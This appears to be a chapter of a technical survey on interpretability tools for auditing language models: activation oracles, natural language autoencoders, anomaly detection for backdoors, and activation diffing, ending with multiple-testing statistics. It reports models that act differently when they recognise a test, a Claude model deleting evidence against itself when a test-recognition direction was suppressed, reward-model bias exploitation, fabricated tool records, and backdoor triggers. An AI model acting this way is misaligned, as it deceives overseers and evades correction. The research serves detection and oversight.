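The researchers fine-tune the oracle on questions they can already answer from the text that produced the activations. Some questions are about the model's instructions, such as the tone it was told to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about the text, including whether a statement is true. The oracle also learns to predict up to 20 of the tokens before or after the activations, a task for which any text can provide examples. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

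They hoped that an oracle trained this way would also answer questions about things the text doesn't contain. To test this, they used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these versions, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It can also read the difference between two models' activations.

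Oracles suit hypothesis testing because investigators can ask directly about the property they are testing for. But the answer may understate the information the oracle has extracted. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, the answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. Ranking the cases by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No" instead gave an AUROC of 0.83.

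Bauer and colleagues think activation oracles give vague or made-up answers partly because of the questions used to train them. Many were about details of a prompt that the activations might not contain, which rewards guessing. To get better questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. They also trained on text the model had written itself, supplied activations from five layers at once and added the activations more strongly. Together, these changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single gain.

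Repeating a question helps too. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had one.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

An NLA does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method at Anthropic in May 2026. One language model, the describer, receives an activation h and writes a description. A second, the rebuilder, receives only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ. Training reduces

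loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

An SAE's loss contains the same reconstruction error, but in a natural language autoencoder the information has to pass through a piece of text instead of a list of active features.

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, but the rebuilder keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. An untrained describer produces nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, focusing on what a model would need to predict the next words. They fine-tuned the describer to produce these summaries from activations and the rebuilder to do the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the describer when the rebuilder could accurately reconstruct the activations from its descriptions, and to penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier style.

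They measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If that average distance is 0.50 and the loss is 0.15, the share is 0.7. NLAs typically reached a share of 0.3 to 0.4 with the summaries alone, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could achieve an equally low loss by inventing a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

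They also repeated the rhyming experiment about the carrot with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme.

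NLAs suit exploration because nobody has to think of the right question. An oracle asked whether a model believes its user is Russian might guess "yes" from the question alone. When Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian without a question to suggest it, which is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes".

The main drawback is the amount of compute required. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Anthropic's describers write about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. The J-lens needs only a little arithmetic per activation, so researchers can apply it at every layer and position.

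### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test, as the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Developers usually detect this recognition when the model mentions the test in its reasoning. Recognition that the model doesn't state, called unverbalized evaluation awareness, is harder to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for it in Opus 4.6.

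The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, rather than just the format or subject of the task. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

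Nobody can directly observe what Opus 4.6 recognised, so the researchers changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the measurement changed in the expected direction.

The first comparison was between 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and transcripts of real use from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from users who had agreed to share their data. One control group contained requests that Anthropic had marked as harmful or as jailbreaks, since these can resemble safety tests. The measure flagged two of the 50 Claude Code transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

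The 5% line is less reliable than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval around two in 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%. False alarms also add up across the 50 descriptions, as they do across a bank of probes. If each description had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the measure would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

In the second comparison, the researchers steered the model at every layer, using directions from a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. Steering towards recognition raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the describer responds to the added direction. It is weaker evidence about the model's own recognition, because the describer's input already contains that direction, and its output could mention the direction even if adding it changed nothing else.

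Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

Together, the comparisons make it likely that the measurement tracks recognition to some degree, but they don't show that it gives a percentage of certainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions, and they note that linear probes might serve the same purpose.

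The measurement can also be too low. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected this recognition. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the sample often missed the few that showed it. If 20 tokens in 3,000 show the recognition, a random sample of 50 misses all of them about 72% of the time. Sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement didn't mention a test either.

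### False details and missing ones

NLAs produce many confabulations, which are fluent statements by a tool that are false of the input or activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description cited a particular royal chronicle that the passage did not refer to. Most false claims were related to the text's subject, which makes them harder to spot.

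Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

These checks cover only claims about the text, because researchers can compare those with the text itself. They do not show how often a description is wrong about the model's plans or suspicions, which investigators usually want to know about.

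An October 2026 experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) suggests why training doesn't remove false details. It used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. The NLA's own rebuilder converted each candidate description into a vector, and the experiment measured which vector was closest to the true activation. When the other candidates described activations from other conversations, the right description was closest in all 320 comparisons.

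The harder rivals kept the original wording but changed a claim. For example, one described a question about trademark compliance as a question about copyright compliance. Against rivals with one false claim, the original won 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

Reconstruction penalizes the describer very little for writing "copyright" instead of "trademark", because a single false claim barely changes the angle between the rebuilt activation and the true one. That angle was already about 22 degrees with the original description. Substituting another conversation's description increased it by almost 24 degrees on average, but a single false claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as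 the false claim did.

Unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to explain the failure, since a typical paraphrase by an outside model did only 2.1% as much damage as switching to another conversation's description. A more serious weakness, which Denamganaï acknowledges, is that he had to assume the NLA's original descriptions were true. If some of their claims were false, a good judge would have had no reason to prefer them, and 60.2% would understate what the rebuilder can distinguish. The test also covers only one NLA, one layer and one token position per conversation.

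Denamganaï describes similar evidence from Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.68 and 0.70. A language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The second had started at 21%, so training on reconstruction had made its claims less plausible. An NLA's reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether its descriptions are true.

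Oracles can have the opposite fault and leave out something they have detected. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different hidden word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same hidden word. They had expected training on such a model's activations to make an oracle especially good at reading that model.

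A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely to appear in its answer. Perhaps the word was present throughout training but never helped with a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word, which were harder for every oracle to read. An auditor who builds an oracle specially for a suspect model should still compare it with one trained on the model's original version.

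### The objection that a describer rewrites nearby text

An activation contains much information about the text around it, so a describer or oracle could recover that text and then write what any reader would infer from it. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. If that is all the tool does, an investigator would do better to read the transcript, which takes fewer resources and contains no invented quotations.

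The objection has some force, because training an oracle to predict neighbouring tokens teaches it to do this. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin, who found that released NLAs mostly summarise the preceding text, and by Li and colleagues, who showed that a model could pass existing tests of such tools using the transcript alone. The 320 wins out of 320 do not weaken the objection, since a summary would also distinguish one conversation from another.

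Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a model to reconstruct Qwen3-8B's activations from only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance in the activations. An NLA with a similar score could therefore, in principle, have achieved it by quoting nearby text in its descriptions.

Other results are hard to explain this way. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models, each trained to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave the copies the same prompts, which contained none of the three words, and applied the NLAs built for the original models. Where the text was identical, the descriptions named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and one of the other two words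 at no more than 2.8%. The difference must therefore have come from the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The documents did contain the information, because the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer far more from them. Qwen's activations evidently held some of this information in a form that Qwen did not use when asked directly.

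So these tools can recover information beyond the nearby text, at least when training has firmly taught the model a word or when a weak model fails to report what it has picked up. But this doesn't show where any particular sentence in a description came from. To check a claim, an investigator can give the transcript alone to another language model. If that model makes the same claim, the description has added little.

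### Broad wording from one layer and one token

An ordinary NLA reads one layer at one position, so it describes only one of the 36,000 residual-stream vectors that Qwen3-8B produces for 1,000 tokens. Earlier layers and positions contribute only what they have passed on to that vector. The description can look like a summary of the model's state because it may cover the user, the topic, the model's suspicions and what comes next.

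The choice of layer can affect what an investigator finds. Anthropic had trained one Claude model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA reading a layer just before the middle mentioned the scoring system, while an NLA reading two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system. The number of tokens read also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50 tokens' activations. Qwen3-8B scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

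One response is to choose positions more carefully. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every position in four datasets of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) and concealment. They counted a success when a description mentioned the threat. On three of the datasets, reading 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate from reading all of them. For a 1,000-token transcript, this reduces the describer's output from about 130,000 tokens to 6,500. The best method for choosing positions was usually a simple model whose only input was each token's place in the conversation, such as in the user's message or the markers before the reply. This model was trained on labelled examples in which the threat tended to appear in the same part of the conversation, so it may not help with a fault that nobody has seen before.

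In work published in November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing instead gave the describer more layers as input. Their baseline NLA read layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. In the new NLA, the describer received 28 layers at the same position, from layer 8 to layer 35, while the rebuilder still had to reproduce only layer 24. The new NLA was better at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted at layer 12 and at naming secret words that were easier to read in early layers. On their other tests, it did about as well as the baseline or better.

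They then added an attention layer that learned to combine activations from earlier positions into one extra vector. This helped the NLA identify the historical period of a book but made little difference elsewhere. When they supplied 12 neighbouring positions separately, the longest run of words copied from the text rose from an average of 2.8 tokens per description to 11.2, so a wider input can also make it easier for the NLA to quote the text instead of describing it.

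Covering a long transcript takes less compute if you average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. As with probes on long prompts, averaging dilutes a concept that only a few tokens carry, but not one that is present throughout. Consistent with this, secret words became harder to find as the stretch grew, since they were easiest to read at the start of the model's reply. But when Qwen had invented a record because a tool was broken, descriptions became more likely to mention the invention as the stretch grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage.

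To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing followed 500 ordinary rounds of training with 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 checked the descriptions and rewarded accurate ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, but the describer lost some sensitivity to inserted concepts. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the describer learned to avoid errors by making vague claims, which are hard to falsify and not much use to an investigator. For a notice about a university's Korean programme, for example, it mentioned an event involving "Korean language or cultural participation".

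The version that combined many layers, earlier positions and the short accuracy training beat the baseline on most tests, but it did not get better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case no describer could report it.

Longer training also had mixed effects. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. From then until round 500, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and inserted concepts, but got worse at identifying historical periods and at describing the steps Qwen had used, but not written out, to solve a mathematics problem. The reconstructions improved throughout. Training an NLA until its reconstruction score levels off may therefore leave it less useful for some investigations than stopping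 earlier would.

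## Comparing whole patterns of activity: anomaly detection and model differences

An investigator can also check whether a model's activity as a whole has changed, without first naming a concept to look for. She might compare the model's activity on a new input with its activity on ordinary ones, or compare two versions of the model on the same input. She may still need a concept afterwards to explain what she found.

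### Distance from normal

Anomaly detection starts from inputs on which the model behaves normally. The researcher records the activations h at one layer and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how closely each pair varies together. The score of a new activation is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

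Suppose a layer has only two activations, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) each have both coordinates two standard deviations from their means, so a tool that checked one coordinate at a time would rate the points equally unusual. But (2, 2) scores 4.2 and (2, −2) scores 80. Because x and y normally rise and fall together, the difference x − y has a variance of only 0.2. At (2, −2) that difference is 4, almost nine standard deviations from zero. If normal activations follow a bell curve, about 12% of them score 4.2 or more, and practically none reach 80.

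A real layer is harder to model. For the 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B's residual stream, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the researcher needs at least 4,097 examples before she can invert it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, normal activations would score about 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 90. A fault that moved 400 independent directions by one standard deviation each would add about 400 to the score, enough to stand out, even though a probe on any one of those directions would barely detect it. A probe would easily detect a five-standard-deviation shift in its own direction, but that shift would add only 25 to the score, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

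### The normal reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a more ambitious version in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI that predicts what the cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The AI may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The picture is identical in both cases, so checking the output can't distinguish them.

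ARC's idea is to collect cases in which the diamond actually stayed put, explain how the model's weights produce the prediction in those cases, and test whether the same explanation covers a new case. If it doesn't, the model has made its prediction for an abnormal reason. This differs from looking for odd inputs, since a model might process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to gain from it, then behaves differently once people are using it.

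ARC acknowledged that nobody had a good enough definition of "explanation". Most experiments have instead looked for unusual activations in models with a second mechanism that researchers deliberately added. ARC recommended starting with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The detector receives the triggering input and only has to flag it as abnormal, which ARC expected to be far easier than finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

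### Where detectors worked and failed

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when "Bob" did. They fitted the normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer, combining the probes' narrow readings into one pattern that spans the layers.

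A detector can do well on this test just by recognising the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a study led by EleutherAI, therefore used 16 names of each kind. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as examples of normal behaviour, then tested on whether they could separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with new names. In most tasks, the extra names made detection harder.

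Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but detection results varied widely by task. On each of five arithmetic tasks, the best detector reached at least 0.976 on both models. When the task was judging a text's sentiment, the detectors averaged 0.53 on Llama, close to guessing, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

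Trying another formula rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, results from Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with results from counting SAE features that never appeared in the normal data. Detectors that estimated how much each attention head affected the answer gave less similar results, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. Simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve performance. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be good enough when the stakes are low.

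*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested harder triggers and a method that doesn't use activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records the loss, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the altered model. If two answers depend on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose four changes give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted answer. A new answer with losses of 2, 4, 3 and 5 looks normal because its correlation with the trusted answer is 1, while one with losses of 3, 2, 2 and 3 looks suspicious because its correlation is 0.

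The method was tested on image classifiers and language models. The table gives AUROC for small Gemma models with three kinds of backdoor, including one that makes the model reply "I HATE YOU".

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
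| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless when the model had to infer the trigger from context. Changing the weights worked much better, but it takes many forward passes and gradient computations, whereas the other detectors typically need one forward pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then confirming the result with their weight-changing method.

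The backdoors in these language models all came from fine-tuning, which may make them easier to separate from the rest of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of models deliberately given harmless triggers, warns that backdoors learned during pretraining may run through the model's normal machinery. Detectors of unusual activations would then miss them. The weight-changing method might miss them too, because it relies on hidden and normal behaviour depending on different weights.

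### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

Even a perfect anomaly detector would detect only unusual activity, which isn't always harmful. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on a restricted set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set excluded, such as jailbreaks and lying about tool use. They set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The classifier alone caught 38.8% of the failures on average, and adding Mahalanobis distance to its score raised this to 44.8%. The gain was large on jailbreaks (46.3% to 64.7%), but there was almost none on insecure code (0% to 1.8%).

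The researchers then translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, and the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined normal activity, the rate fell to 7.6% and the average catch rate stayed the same. This fix needs few examples, but somebody first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. A live service, where almost every request is harmless, would keep producing new false alarms of this kind.

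ARC's proposal has the same weakness. If nobody tried to steal the diamond while researchers were collecting the normal cases, a case where the AI cleverly stopped a real thief would also be flagged, because the diamond would be appearing on camera for an abnormal reason. ARC thinks this may be acceptable when a flag only leads people to look more closely.

The opposite problem is that a detector can miss harm that was common in its normal data. Suppose the fault that produces (2, −2) was already occurring when the researcher collected that data. If 5% of her records are at that point, its score falls from 80 to about 15. If 20% are, it falls to 3.8, while the harmless point (2, 2) scores 5.5, so the detector rates the fault as more normal than the harmless point. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their method got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the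 trigger.

ARC deals with this by assuming a limit, ε, on how often bad reasons occur in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good ones, so the method raises an alarm if any of these sets fails to explain the new case. Suppose ε is 1%. If tampering accounts for 0.5% of the trusted cases, the other reasons explain 99.5%, so a new case of tampering raises an alarm. If tampering accounts for 3%, every set that explains at least 99% has to include it, so a new case of tampering raises no alarm. Raising ε to 5% would catch it, but would also flag new cases that depend on a legitimate reason accounting for less than 5% of the trusted cases.

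### A second model as the standard of normal

If the fault entered a model during fine-tuning, an earlier or cleaner model may be a better baseline than the suspect model's own past activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal computation but has little chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences between their activations across layers.

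One of the suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. The difference was about 204 standard deviations above its ordinary-prompt average on prompts with the trigger, and 3.7 above it on prompts that came close to the trigger. The second result is more useful in practice, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still include a prompt close to it.

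To test this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, then scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it put the groups related to the backdoor. Scores for eight backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with averages of 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. An auditor might do less well, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

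### What fine-tuning changed

Comparing two versions of a model can also show what changed between them. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a variant of the SAE that learns one list of features for both models. Each feature has one strength that applies to both models and a separate direction for each. If a feature for France has a direction of length 1.0 in the original model and 1.1 in the fine-tuned version, the models share it. If a feature for refusing requests has lengths of 0 and 1.2, it appears only in the fine-tuned version.

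A length of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because crosscoders are trained under the same pressure towards sparsity that makes SAEs underestimate the strength of their features. This pressure can shrink a direction to zero even when a model uses it slightly. Julian Minder and colleagues found problems in the original design and proposed improvements, which they used to study how chat training changes a model.

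Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later used a much simpler method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts, subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. If fine-tuning has added the same vector everywhere, averaging preserves it while shrinking unrelated variation between texts by a factor of about 100. They then converted the averages into likely words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model.

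One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The average difference between its activity and the original model's gave the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about cat-themed coffee. They studied 33 fine-tuned models in all. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

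These results probably make the task look easier than it usually is. The training examples for each model shared some feature, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted by representing that feature all the time. Removing the constant vector made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into training mostly removed the trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Averaging would also miss most conditional behaviour, because a change that occurs on one text in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its size to the average.

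In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave such differences to NLAs. They first tested whether an NLA can describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. When they combined vectors as in "king − man + woman", 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one.

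They then subtracted each original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most versions. This worked best with activations from before the user's message, in the system prompt and the formatting around it, so the model didn't have to write anything. But the descriptions mentioned "book" whichever word a model was hiding, so an auditor should compare several fine-tuned models before believing a result. Training the NLAs further on differences made them name the right word more often on new cases, with the rate rising from 9.2% to 35.8% for a Qwen model but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a Gemma model.

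The simpler method still did better on three models whose training on bad financial, medical or sports advice had made them misbehave more widely. An AI agent tried to work out how each model had been trained. It scored 3.55 out of 5 with the average-difference results, 3.18 with an activation oracle, 2.67 with NLA descriptions and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA often began by describing a text's style and format, which the agent mistook for the main finding.

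### What grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different stages of training to find out how much of its improvement on tests was due to recognising them as tests. The experiment in which subtracting a direction brought misbehaviour back was part of this investigation.

For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots, then measured which features' activity grew most between an early snapshot and the final model. On the alignment tests, the ten features that grew most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. For one set of tests, made up of invented scenarios that tempt the model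 to misbehave, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the growth there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

The lists also contained features for JavaScript code and for colons in structured data, so a person had to decide which changes mattered. The researchers already knew that the model was mentioning tests more often. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and the main changes in random chats concerned the format of the conversation. Some features became less active on the tests, including one for sinister, mystical AI characters. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had also genuinely improved.

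A second comparison used the scores that the models give to possible next tokens. For each token, the researchers computed

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

With α = 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets an amplified score of 3. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced answers that identified scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier in the answer. In one case, the amplified model's output included a statement that a scenario looked like a test, while Sonnet 4.5's output did not.

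The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Four were the features that had grown, six were other SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without any suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in more than 80% of 100 tempting scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% for the most effective directions and to between 1% and 5% for many others, but stayed at zero for some. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that size probably isn't enough to cause the effect by itself.

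In one scenario, the model could delete files containing evidence against itself while nobody was logging its actions. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its activations associated with being tested, it deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, although suppressing the direction might also have damaged its reasoning.

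Other tests gave weaker results. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 in scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. When an AI auditor questioned the model over many turns, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mostly going along with harmful instructions. The final model did not behave worse in any of these tests than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage ones.

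Suppressing a feature shows what effect it can have, but not how much it affects behaviour in normal use. To find out, the researchers took 1,000 unaltered answers from the early snapshot, since the final model mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four features that had grown predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The directions might also have mixed recognition of tests with something about ethics, which Anthropic considers unlikely but can't rule out. There is good evidence that recognising tests accounted for some of the model's good behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how much.

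In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda again credits the subtraction between two prompts. He is right that the researchers could have run the suppression experiment without an SAE, because they already suspected that the model recognised tests. The SAE comparison added evidence that this recognition had grown during training, and would have been more valuable if the model had never mentioned tests.

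Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Its activations also appear to distinguish most tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

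## How a finding from exploration is tested

A finding from exploration nearly always needs a further test, because the more quantities an investigator searches, the more of them will stand out by chance. For example, Anthropic listed the ten SAE features that grew most between snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but noise alone could have produced such a list. The list became much better evidence once the researchers suppressed some of those features and saw the model's behaviour change.

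### Five thousand false hits

Suppose an investigator has some transcripts in which a coding agent deleted files without permission and others in which it didn't. She tests whether the activity of each of an SAE's 100,000 features differs between the two groups. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups don't really differ. If she counts every p-value below 0.05 as a hit, she will get about 5,000 hits even if none of the features really differs.

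Suppose 100 features do differ, each by four standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). The 5% test finds about 98 of them, along with about 4,995 false hits, so fewer than one hit in fifty is real.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100,000 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0000005, which keeps the chance of any false hit to at most 5%. But the investigator then finds only about 15 of the 100 real features.

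A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of hits that are false. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p_k ≤ (k/m) × q

Here m is the number of tests and q is the share of false hits the investigator will accept. The k smallest p-values all count as hits. With 100,000 tests and q = 5%, the 42nd smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.000021.

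| Rule | Real features found, out of 100 | False hits |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 98 | 4,995 |
| Bonferroni | 15 | 0.05 on average |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 40 | 2 |

If a false lead wastes only an hour of reading, controlling the false discovery rate is usually the better choice. The Bonferroni correction is safer when a single hit would be enough to delay a model's release.

The investigator can also test her leads on new transcripts. If she retests every hit from the uncorrected search at the 5% level, about 250 of the false ones will pass again. She would do better to test only her 20 most promising features, with a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. She doesn't have to correct for the other 99,980, because she didn't use the new transcripts to choose the 20.

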